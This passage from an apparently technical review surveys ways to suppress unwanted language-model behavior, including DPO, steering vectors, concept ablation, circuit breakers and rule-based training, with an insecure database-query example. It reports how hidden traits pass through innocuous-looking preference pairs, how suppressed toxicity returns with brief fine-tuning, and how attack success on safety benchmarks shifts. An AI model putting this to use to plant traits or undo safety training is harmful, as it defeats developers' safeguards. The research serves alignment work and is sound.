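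This makes a complete password about seven times as likely as chance, but chance is 1 in 4 × 10²², so nobody could recover a password by sampling. The sevenfold increase was also temporary, and it was measured at the best moment in phase 3.

Roger designed the setup to produce the effect. He had to use the two prefixes and freeze the second half of the network during phase 2, so that the model would store the passwords in layers that "reverse" prompts could also use. The effect disappeared when the held-out passwords made up 25% or more of the fixed ones. In tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, only some of the Pythia models showed it. In the forum post *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively Reinforced Text*, Roger calls this a worst-case toy setting, but expects freezing to matter less in much larger networks.

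Something like phase 3 could happen in practice if a developer used exploits as rejected answers for a coding assistant, then trained the same model to write some of them for security testing. The experiment suggests that the remaining exploits could become slightly more likely when the model does security testing. Roger also points out a more direct leak that doesn't require phase 3. If DPO makes a specific password abnormally unlikely, someone who can read the model's token probabilities may be able to identify it.

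Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested IPO, a close relative of DPO, on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They counted a planted code example as memorized if a model, given its start, reproduced the rest almost exactly. Memorization was more likely after IPO than after reinforcement learning, where only a separate reward model trains on the examples. The result is a good reason to keep secrets out of preferred answers, but it doesn't measure what models learn from rejected ones, because the planted examples were positive.

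Training on pairs can also instill a trait that neither answer openly displays. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. The method takes a system prompt describing a trait, such as sycophancy, and selects the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset for which the prompt most increases a model's preference for the chosen answer. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but DPO on them strengthened it in several other models, compared with DPO on randomly selected pairs.

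The trait comes from the contrast between the answers, so this doesn't show that models learn facts from rejected text. But it does mean DPO can teach any consistent difference within the pairs. If one model wrote all the secure queries and another wrote all the insecure ones, DPO could also teach the first model's other habits.

### What DPO changes inside the model

Most mechanistic studies of DPO have looked at toxic language. They focus on *neurons*, units that each add a fixed vector to the model's internal state when they activate. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. The model's toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

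After DPO, the neurons that promote toxic words were still there, and their vectors had barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state so that these neurons activated less. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the neurons ten times as sensitive, toxicity returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency, which showed that DPO had left the model able to write toxic text.

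Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that the change is spread out, but found that toxic neurons play a smaller part. They copied the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons from the DPO-trained model into the original one. Across four models with up to 8 billion parameters, this produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved toward it.

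Copying all the neurons that moved away from toxicity reproduced about 85% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 94% in Gemma-2-2B and more than 100% in the other two models. This supports the explanation, but these neurons make up about half of the total, so they aren't a small mechanism that a developer could remove.

*MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO more simply, as adding roughly the same vector to the model's internal state for every prompt. This fits the shift that Lee and colleagues found. The approximation is less suitable for behavior that depends on context, such as using `'%s'` in a log message but not in a database query.

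Further training can also easily remove the change. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, report that toxicity remains detectable in a model's activations after DPO and that brief fine-tuning can bring it back. Their attacks use as few as ten toxic examples. They propose using the same pairs to change the activations directly, an approach that belongs with the methods in the next section.

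There is some evidence that preference training does more than hide a harmful ability and may concentrate it in fewer weights, which would make it easier to remove. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed the weights most responsible for harmful answers. For the same small loss of general ability, this reduced harmfulness by 47% in the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and by 92% in its chat version. In versions of OLMo trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, the reduction lasted even after the researchers disabled the model's refusals, but it did not last in the version with only supervised fine-tuning. The harmful ability was still there after preference training, until the researchers removed those weights.

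### Choosing pairs and monitoring training

The two answers should differ clearly in the target behavior and as little as possible in everything else. Two parameterized queries make a poor pair, even if one is tidier. A secure and an insecure version of the same function make a better pair, but they may still be too similar for the model. Razin and colleagues tested chat answers, not code, so it is unclear whether their findings apply here. A short trial run on the highest-scoring pairs would show whether the secure version loses probability.

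A good way to get such pairs is to have the model write both answers. The developer can ask for secure code in a system prompt, then remove that prompt and use the answer as the preferred one, with the model's ordinary insecure answer as the rejected one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing this method over human-written refusals. The training used $\beta = 0.1$, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and one pass through more than 100,000 pairs covering safety, writing and instruction following. If the system prompt stays in place, the pairs can instead teach the model to obey a stated ban, which a later section covers.

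During training, the developer should log the preferred and rejected probabilities separately, since the loss and the gap between them look healthy in both outcome A and outcome B. It also helps to track the model's most likely answer and some good and bad answers that are not in the pairs:

| What the log shows | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | Training is working on these pairs | Check other versions of the behavior |
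| Both fall, other good answers rise | Benign displacement | Continue, but keep sampling answers |
| Both fall, bad answers rise | Catastrophic displacement | Remove pairs whose answers are too similar |
| Almost everything falls except the most likely answer | Squeezing | Stop earlier or use the model's own answers |

DPO, like an unlikelihood penalty, can make a different insecure token more likely. In the earlier example, `'%s'` had a probability of 60%, `'{}'` had 30%, and the safe token `?` had 10%. Lowering the logit of `'%s'` by 1 and raising that of `?` by 1 increases the probability of `?` to 34%, but it also increases that of `'{}'` to 38%. The developer would need to add pairs that reject `'{}'` as well.

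## Acting on the model's internal representations

Preference training seems to shift a model's internal state by roughly the same vector for every prompt. A developer who can find such a vector can act on it directly. The methods in this section change or constrain a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

Methods that act on the model's internal representations are good at preventing emergent misalignment, but the evidence that they can stop a narrow habit is much weaker. In one experiment, steering removed nearly all of the broad misbehavior caused by training on insecure code, but the model still wrote just as much insecure code.

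### How to compute and apply a steering vector

To get a direction for careless coding, a developer could have the model answer the same $N$ requests twice, once with a system prompt that asks for careless code and once with a prompt that asks for careful code. A second model discards the answers in which the prompt had no effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, then average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer and subtract:

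$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{-}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the average activation for request $i$ with the trait, and $h_i^{-}$ is the average without it. To steer the model, the developer adds the vector to the activation $h$ at that layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive strength $\alpha$ increases the trait, and a negative one reduces it. The vector captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers, so if the careful answers also contain more comments, subtracting the vector will probably add comments.

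There are three main ways to use such a direction:

| Method | When it acts | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time steering | Whenever the model runs | Subtract the vector |
| Preventative steering | During fine-tuning only | Add the vector |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | During fine-tuning only | Remove whatever lies along the direction |

Adding a bad trait during training follows the same logic as an inoculation prompt. If the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to learn it. Suppose a model writes insecure queries in 10% of its answers, and 90% of the answers in the fine-tuning data are insecure. Suppose also that the vector adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of an insecure query, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and that training continues until the model matches the data with the vector switched on:

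| Added to the log-odds | Insecure answers at the start, vector on | Insecure answers after training, vector off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |
| 4.4 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 98% | 2% |

In this idealized case, a strong enough vector leaves the model better than it was before training. Real fine-tuning can also change the answers in ways the vector doesn't account for.

### Steering in use or during training

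Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compares it with inference-time steering on a model fine-tuned to learn new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%. Both kinds of steering returned hallucinations to their level before fine-tuning, but inference-time steering cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Preventative steering reduced accuracy only slightly and largely preserved the MMLU score.

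Inference-time steering affects every answer, including those unrelated to the trait. In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a fixed vector meant to strengthen refusals also makes a model reject many harmless requests. They multiply the vector by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how closely a request's activations resemble those of requests known to need steering. A coding assistant could use such a gate to apply the vector only to database requests.

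Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using an "evil" vector and four fine-tuning datasets of subtly bad answers. They measured misaligned answers both to general questions and to new questions from the training domain:

| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steering | Same domain, no steering | Same domain, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
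| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Kaczér and colleagues count it as a success when the narrow behavior survives, because they write for companies that let customers fine-tune models for their own purposes. For a developer who wants fewer insecure queries, the first row is a failure. The behavior probably survived because the vector represented evil intent, which a model doesn't need to write an insecure query. A vector built from insecure and secure code might work better, but the experiment didn't include one.

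The results come from single training runs and depend heavily on the steering strength, $\alpha$. After training on insecure code, 19% of the model's general answers were incoherent without steering, 3% with $\alpha = 5$, and 55% with $\alpha = 1$. A developer who tried only this low setting would have concluded that the method damages the model.

Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on school math problems raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added during training, accuracy ended at 66% for $\alpha = 1$ and 38% for $\alpha = 5$, while an inoculation prompt did no harm. In reinforcement learning, the steered model writes its own training answers, so a vector that disrupts its reasoning also damages its training data.

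A simpler defense did nearly as well as steering on the 7-billion-parameter model. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary chat examples into the training data at a rate of 5%, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, compared with 97% for steering. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the reductions were about 87% with the chat examples and 98% with steering. Adding the examples also left the insecure code unchanged.

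### When one direction moves another trait

The directions for different traits can overlap. Moving an activation by $\alpha v$ also moves it by $\alpha\, v \cdot r$ along any other direction $r$ of length 1. If the cosine of the angle between $v$ and a "refusal" direction is 0.3, moving the activation 10 units along $v$ also moves it 3 units toward refusing, and tests of the intended trait won't reveal this.

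Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for such effects. They fine-tuned three models on data that display sycophancy or hallucination, and raised the steering strength from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At each strength they measured the trait, coherence, MMLU and three safety benchmarks. HarmBench and StrongREJECT measure how often attacks succeed and how harmful the answers are, while XSTest measures compliance with plainly unsafe requests. The arrows below run from no steering to full strength:

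| Vector and model | Trait at full strength | HarmBench attack success | XSTest unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% | Not given |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% | Levels off at 25–30% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% | Levels off at 37–43% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → 6.5% |
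| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | Slight rise |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where the models still hallucinated in over 96% of test answers. Coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, and MMLU hardly moved, so the usual checks would not have shown the change.

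The drop may have occurred because the vector preserved safety that the models already had, without adding any. Before any steering, the models trained on hallucination data were far easier to attack than those trained on sycophancy data (61% compared with 8% for Llama). Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data eroded refusals and that steering partly prevented this.

The sycophancy results are more worrying. On the 14-billion-parameter model, compliance on XSTest rose by 17 points while the HarmBench score did not change, so a developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed the increase. The smaller changes in the table could be noise, because the audit used single runs without confidence intervals.

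The audit also found a weaker effect on the traits themselves. Chen and Arditi got hallucinations back to baseline, but in the audit most of the trained trait survived at full strength. Tang and colleagues trained on examples of the trait, which presumably pushes the model toward it more strongly than training on new facts does. They also stopped at a strength of 3, while Kaczér and colleagues got their best results at 5.

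### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) in 2025. It removes the part of each activation that lies in an unwanted *subspace*, meaning a set of directions and all their combinations:

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. If an activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), ablation changes the activation to (0, 4). Ablation sets the first number to zero whatever its value, while steering would shift it by a fixed amount. The gradient passes through the same operation, so training can't reduce the loss by using the removed directions at the ablated layers. The developer stops removing these directions once training ends.

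The original method finds the directions by comparing activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run. It extracts either the main components of the difference or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and decides which directions are unwanted. This method requires training the model twice, first with the problem and then without it.

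The idea works well against emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a "persona" subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%, about the same as with no intervention. Adding the persona subspace to an untouched model made it misaligned, which is good evidence that the subspace helps cause the behavior. The removal has to act on the activations, since applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect. However, a random subspace may carry less of the model's activity, which would make removing it a milder intervention.

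Training can also produce an unwanted behavior despite a blocked direction. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that discourages the model from strengthening a fixed set of internal features during fine-tuning. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data without hurting performance on the intended task. But the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. A developer using either method should test the model at several points in training.

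Concept ablation did less well in the nine setups Riché and colleagues used to test inoculation adapters. On average, it offered a worse tradeoff between keeping the desired trait and suppressing the undesired one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. In three setups where a prompt couldn't bring out the undesired trait, ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting, and preventative steering worked in two of the three. They took their directions from the inoculation adapter instead of an ordinary fine-tuning run, so these results don't directly measure the original method.

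Enkhbayar's most successful repair of the warning-trained model, holding features at zero during further fine-tuning, belongs to the same family.

### Losses on internal states

A loss can also apply to activations directly. The best-known example is *circuit breakers*, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed to interrupt a model as it starts to write something harmful. With $h_0$ for the original model's activation and $h$ for the trained model's, the loss has two parts:

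$$L = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_0, h)\big) + c_r \lVert h_0 - h \rVert$$

The first part of the loss applies to harmful text and reaches zero once the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. The second part applies to ordinary text and keeps the activations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first part and ends with equal weight on both. As with loss masking, the model reads the harmful text without being trained to write it.

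For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues removed the request from each harmful example and kept only the answer, because including the request might activate the refusal instead of the state they wanted to disrupt. The average success rate across direct requests and nine attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. However, Llama refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. Protection also depended on how closely the harmful training examples matched the kind of harm tested.

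*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) soon disputed the robustness claims. Newer methods for preventing emergent misalignment have mostly tried to constrain particular features or directions instead. A general penalty on changes to activations seems too blunt, since Kaczér and colleagues found that penalizing the distance between the old and new activations had almost no effect on emergent misalignment.

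Like unlikelihood penalties, circuit breakers don't specify what the model should write instead. Breaking into nonsense halfway through is an acceptable result when the developer wants to stop a model from writing an exploit, but it doesn't fix a coding assistant that writes faulty database queries, because a query that ends in nonsense is also faulty.

Zou and colleagues also tried reading the activations without changing them. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful states and stopped the answer whenever it detected one. For Llama, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with this detector and 3.1% with circuit breakers, at the same rate of false refusals. The attackers didn't know about the detector, so 6.8% is probably an underestimate. Still, the detector needs no change to the weights, and the developer can replace the interrupted answer with a proper refusal.

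### Using steering to produce training examples

Rare behavior gives reinforcement learning little to reward or penalize. To get around this, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, introduced *vector-steered policy optimization*, which uses a steering vector to produce more varied answers. For each request, the model writes several answers at different strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. An answer written at strength $s$ gets the reward

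$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha s$$

where $\alpha$ now sets how much the behavior counts relative to the task. Training compares the rewards within the group and updates the model *without* the vector, so the developer doesn't need to steer it later.

For example, with a vector for secure coding, $\alpha = 1$, and a task reward of 1 for code that runs, the rewards are 0.7, 0.85, 0, 1.15 and 1.3 if every answer except the unsteered one runs. The average is 0.8, so training makes the two answers steered toward security more likely, makes the one at −0.15 slightly more likely, and makes the other two less likely. The second term rewards the strength of the steering, and nothing checks whether the query is secure. If the vector mostly produces comments about security, the model will learn to write comments.

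Zhang and colleagues built each vector from 200 pairs of answers that a stronger model had rewritten to show more or less of a behavior. In the test closest to suppressing a bad habit, they trained Qwen3-4B to resist misleading statements in the user's message. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 64.2%, higher than with any other method they tried. Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly because many groups of answers contained no correct one to reward.

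The method also changed style more effectively. When the goal was expert-level explanations, the expertise score on a general knowledge test rose from 26.3 to 64.3, compared with 30.6 when the reward included a judge's rating of the style. Accuracy was also higher, at 75.4% compared with 63.5%. None of the experiments tried to remove a harmful behavior. In principle, steering toward a rare exploit would give training more examples to penalize, which the earlier methods lacked, but the model would also have to write exploits during training.

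### Telling, blocking or suppressing

In the game Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, used 194 Italian cards to compare three ways to enforce a prohibition while a model runs, with no training involved. Descriptions by Gemma-3-4B followed the rules this often:

| Method | Descriptions that followed the rules |
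|---|---|
| No mention of the forbidden words | 34.0% |
| Prompt that lists the forbidden words | 91.2% |
| Related tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% |
| Forbidden words blocked as they appear | 96.4% |
| Forbidden concepts suppressed internally | 55.7% |

To suppress the forbidden words internally, the researchers gave the model a short sentence containing each word and picked the sparse autoencoder feature that responded most strongly. They then steered the model away from the average of those features. A feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model write it, which could explain the poor result. They also didn't tell the model about the forbidden words in this condition, so combining prompting with steering might do better.

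A second copy of Gemma tried to guess the target word from each description. The word was among its ten most likely guesses for 21.1% of descriptions after internal suppression, 17.0% when forbidden words were blocked as they appeared, and 11.3% with the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that suppression leaves the model with the associations it needs to write a good clue. A simpler explanation is that many of these descriptions still used forbidden words, which make the target easier to guess.

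If a prohibition covers exact strings and the developer controls how the model generates text, few methods work better than blocking those strings. A ban on `'%s'` would stop that form of the insecure query, but it would also block legitimate log messages and still allow `'{}'`. Internal methods make more sense for behavior that a word list can't identify, such as malicious intent.

### Finding a direction, a layer and a strength

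All of these methods require access to the model's activations, and the training methods also require control over its weights. A developer who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's interface can usually change the training text but can't add a vector at layer 20.

The steering strength and layer that work for one model don't reliably work for another. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), the recommended strength of 2 for an "evil" vector worked on a Qwen model but produced garbage on two others, so the researchers halved it after reading the outputs. For the layer, they simply used the middle one in each model. Tang and colleagues had no tested layer for their 14-billion-parameter model, so they chose layer 34 of 48, in proportion to layer 20 of 28 in the smaller model.

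Finding a clean direction is the hardest part. If the model won't show the trait on request, the prompts produce no contrast to average. In several of Riché and colleagues' setups, the standard filter discarded every pair for this reason, so they had to keep the pairs with the largest difference instead.

For the database example, the developer could start with pairs of secure and insecure functions that do the same job, and compute vectors at several layers. A first test that takes little compute is to add each vector to the original model. A useful vector should make insecure queries more common while the code still runs, and should have little effect on log messages, refusals or answers to unrelated questions. If it mainly produces broken code, the direction isn't specific enough to use in training.

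## Turning a written rule into a training signal

A steering vector for careless coding is hard to isolate, but a developer can state a rule against it in one sentence: "Never paste user input into a database query." The developer can then use that sentence to write and judge training examples, so that the loss function penalizes violations.

Turning a rule into a training signal can work much better than stating it in a prompt. In one experiment, a chat model whose prompt banned a topic brought it up in 34% of test conversations, the same rate as with no ban. After training on pairs of answers, one that broke such a ban and one that kept it, the rate fell to 15%.

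### From a sentence to training examples

The procedure has five steps, although some methods skip or merge a few:

1. Write the rule.
2. Collect requests that tempt the model to break it, along with similar requests to which it doesn't apply.
3. Have a model answer the requests, then criticize and rewrite its answers with the rule in its prompt.
4. Have a judge, usually another model, check the answers against the rule.
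5. Train on the results.

Most of the text that this produces never becomes a training target:

| Text | Fine-tuning on rewritten answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Removed | Removed, or kept as context | Removed, or kept as context |
| First answer, which breaks the rule | Discarded | Pushed down, relative to the rewrite | Pushed down if its reward is low |
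| Critique | Discarded | Discarded | Not needed |
| Rewritten answer | Pushed up | Pushed up, relative to the first answer | Not needed |
| Judge's verdict | Selects examples | Selects the preferred answer | Becomes the reward |

If the developer removes the rule from the prompt before training, the model learns to follow it by default, whereas leaving it in teaches the model to follow the rule when someone states it. Removing the rule also makes each training step on a good answer larger, because the model is less likely to give that answer without the rule.

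### Why a ban in the prompt can fail

A developer could skip all this if models reliably obeyed prompts. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses a word that its prompt forbids. Each of the 2,500 questions had a natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and the prompt banned that word. Rana measured the word's probability without the ban, then sampled 16 answers with it:

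| Probability of the word without the ban | Answers that used the word despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

(The first version of the paper contained several coding errors. These numbers come from the corrected version.)

The ban achieved little for words that were already unlikely. Judging from Rana's figures, the ban left the average probability in the first row roughly unchanged. It slightly lowered the probability in most cases but raised it by 41 points in the 6% of cases where the forbidden word became the model's top answer. Naming a rare exploit to forbid it could have a similar effect.

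Across all probabilities, the ban made the word more likely in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. For the most likely words, the last layer's feed-forward part added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted only 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. When Rana replaced a late layer's activations in successful cases with those from a run without the ban, the word's probability rose by up to 38 points. The late layers therefore carry much of the ban's effect.

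This suggests that many bans fail because the model responds to them too weakly, which training might correct. The experiment covers only one model and one-word answers, and prompts can work better in other settings, as in the Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues.

### How laboratories came to train on written rules

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer harmful requests, then criticize and rewrite its answers under principles drawn at random from a list of 16. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, leaving out the principles and critiques. This model then wrote pairs of answers, and another model judged which answer in each pair better followed a principle. The researchers used these judgments to train a *preference model*, which scores answers, and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers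 found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm, a result that fine-tuning on the rewritten answers alone did not produce.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also trains on the model's reasoning. OpenAI put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, had a model reason and answer, and removed the rules before fine-tuning on the reasoning and the answer. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the model learns to recall them when they aren't in the prompt. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the rules. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), some later versions use a different model to write the examples, and larger models wrote fewer harmful examples.

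Anthropic and OpenAI both still train toward a written document. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's models. Kutasov and colleagues describe three parts of that training: documents about the constitution, fine-tuning on answers that follow it, and reinforcement learning in varied situations. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presented the company's rules as a target for training and evaluation, not as a claim that its models already comply. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released tests that measure how well models follow those rules.

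### Teaching a model to obey a stated ban

Some rules apply only in certain deployments. A chatbot that helps students apply to British universities might have to avoid discussing American ones, while the same model deployed elsewhere should discuss both. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained models to avoid whatever topic the system prompt bans and to discuss a named alternative instead.

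Researchers used GPT-4 to list about 2,500 pairs of competing topics, such as Nike and Adidas. A 70-billion-parameter model then planned and wrote conversations in which the chatbot eventually mentions the banned topic from a pair. The same model criticized the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the topic. The researchers hid the conversation plan during this step because the model otherwise tended to leave the topic in. They also discarded conversations in which the chatbot mentioned the topic too early or the rewrite still contained it.

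This produced 162,000 conversations. The original last reply became the rejected answer and the rewrite the preferred one, so nobody had to rank answers. Castricato and colleagues trained two OpenHermes chat models on these pairs with DPO for one epoch. They set $\beta$ to 0.5 to keep the models close to their original behavior, since the gradient from each pair shrinks much sooner at that setting than at the common 0.1.

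The test used pairs of topics that were not in the training data:

| Model | Mentions the topic, no ban | Mentions the topic, ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The middle column shows that the models learned to obey the ban without learning to avoid the topics in general. This suits a chatbot with different rules in different places, but a developer who wants secure queries even when the prompt doesn't mention security should remove the rule before training. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

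The remaining 15% may overstate the failure rate. The judge counted any mention of the topic as a failure, so it could have counted a polite refusal that named the topic. A larger gap is that no model was fine-tuned on the rewritten replies alone, so the experiment shows that the pairs worked but not that the rejected replies were necessary.

### Comparing the same model with and without the rule

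DPO penalizes a whole rejected answer, although only a few of its tokens may break the rule. *DUET* (Li, Li and Que, 2026) looks for those tokens by running a model twice, once with the prohibition in the prompt and once without it. The method is a form of *on-policy distillation*, in which a "student" model writes an answer and learns to match a "teacher" model's token probabilities at each position.

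The two teachers have identical weights, so any difference between their predictions comes from their prompts. The teacher with the prohibition also gets a short reminder to comply and to decide carefully whether to answer or refuse. The student's prompt contains the prohibition but not the reminder.

At most positions the teachers nearly agree, and the method ignores those. It keeps the 10% of positions with the largest disagreement, plus two neighbors on each side, so it can still train on up to half of an answer. At these positions, the loss pulls the student toward the teacher with the rule and penalizes tokens that the other teacher prefers. It also pulls the student toward an exaggerated target, which extends the difference between the teachers' logits. The table applies this to the database query, with invented probabilities and an extension equal to the original difference:

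| Next token | Teacher without the rule | Teacher with the rule | Exaggerated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'%s'` (insecure) | 60% | 20% | 1.8% |
| `'{}'` (insecure) | 30% | 20% | 3.5% |
| `?` (safe) | 10% | 60% | 94.7% |

Both targets lower the probabilities of both insecure tokens without the developer having to list them. The penalty alone would not lower both. If the student starts with the probabilities in the first column of numbers, the penalty raises the logit of `'{}'` by 0.05, while the pull toward the teacher with the rule lowers it by 0.10 and the pull toward the exaggerated target lowers it by about 0.27.

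The roughly 2,500 training examples cover private information, safety, business content, software tools and company procedures. They include three kinds of request:

- *Induction queries* naturally lead to a violation. In the database example, a user might ask for a quick one-line lookup by name.
- *Boundary queries* look harmless but could still lead to one, such as a request to "build the search text for this customer form."
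- *Normal queries* come from the same setting but don't involve the prohibition, such as a request to format a log message with `'%s'`.

About a quarter of the examples are normal queries. A separate loss term keeps the student close to the teacher on these queries to prevent unnecessary refusals.

A Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion parameters obeyed the prohibition in 72.3% of the induction and boundary tests, up from 41.5%. It beat its 7-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 59.3% with the reminder, and the best competing method, which scored 54.8%. On Qwen3-1.7B the lead was much smaller, at 83.8% compared with 81.3% for ordinary distillation from one teacher, a difference of 15 of 600 test queries. The method therefore seems most useful when the teacher often breaks the rule.

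The researchers also removed parts of the method, using the Qwen2.5 models:

| Version | Obeys the prohibition | Answers normal queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 93% |
| Teacher writes the training answers | 58.3% | 90% |
| Only the teacher with the rule | 58.8% | 89% |
| Trains on every token | 66.0% | 88% |
| No exaggerated target | 63.7% | 90% |
| No penalty | 67.0% | 89% |
| No term for normal queries | 73.0% | 62% |

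The last row matters most to a developer. Without the term for normal queries, obedience looked slightly better, but the model stopped answering almost a third of the legitimate requests it had answered before.

Li, Li and Que argue that SFT and DPO are poorly suited to this task, but their comparisons don't include an ordinary version of either. The nearest test of SFT is the second row, where the student learns from answers the teacher wrote. The nearest preference method is AlignDistil, which derives its targets from two preference-trained models and reached only 43.5% on Qwen2.5 and 55.5% on Qwen3-1.7B. These results favor training on the student's own mistakes, but they don't show how well DPO would have done with well-chosen pairs.

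### What the written rule adds

Training on the rule's text alone may achieve nothing. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a game in which a model discovers a hidden rule for classifying examples. After training on a statement of the rule, the model classified new cases no better than chance. Training the same weights on examples of behavior that followed the rule raised its score to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, nearly matching the 0.88 it reached with the information in its prompt. More aggressive training raised the score to 0.995 but lowered the model's ability to follow a different rule from the prompt by 18 points. Penalizing one behavior too hard could therefore make a model worse at following other prohibitions.

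A rule's main advantage over a list of bad tokens is that a judge or teacher can apply it to answers nobody anticipated. "Never paste user input into a query" covers `'%s'`, `'{}'` and every other way of joining strings. The topic experiment shows that models can learn to obey bans on new topics, but their obedience to very different instructions improves less. On SysBench, an outside test of many kinds of system-prompt instruction, the student trained by Li, Li and Que satisfied 34.4% of the requirements, up from 30.4%, while its teacher satisfied 62.5%.

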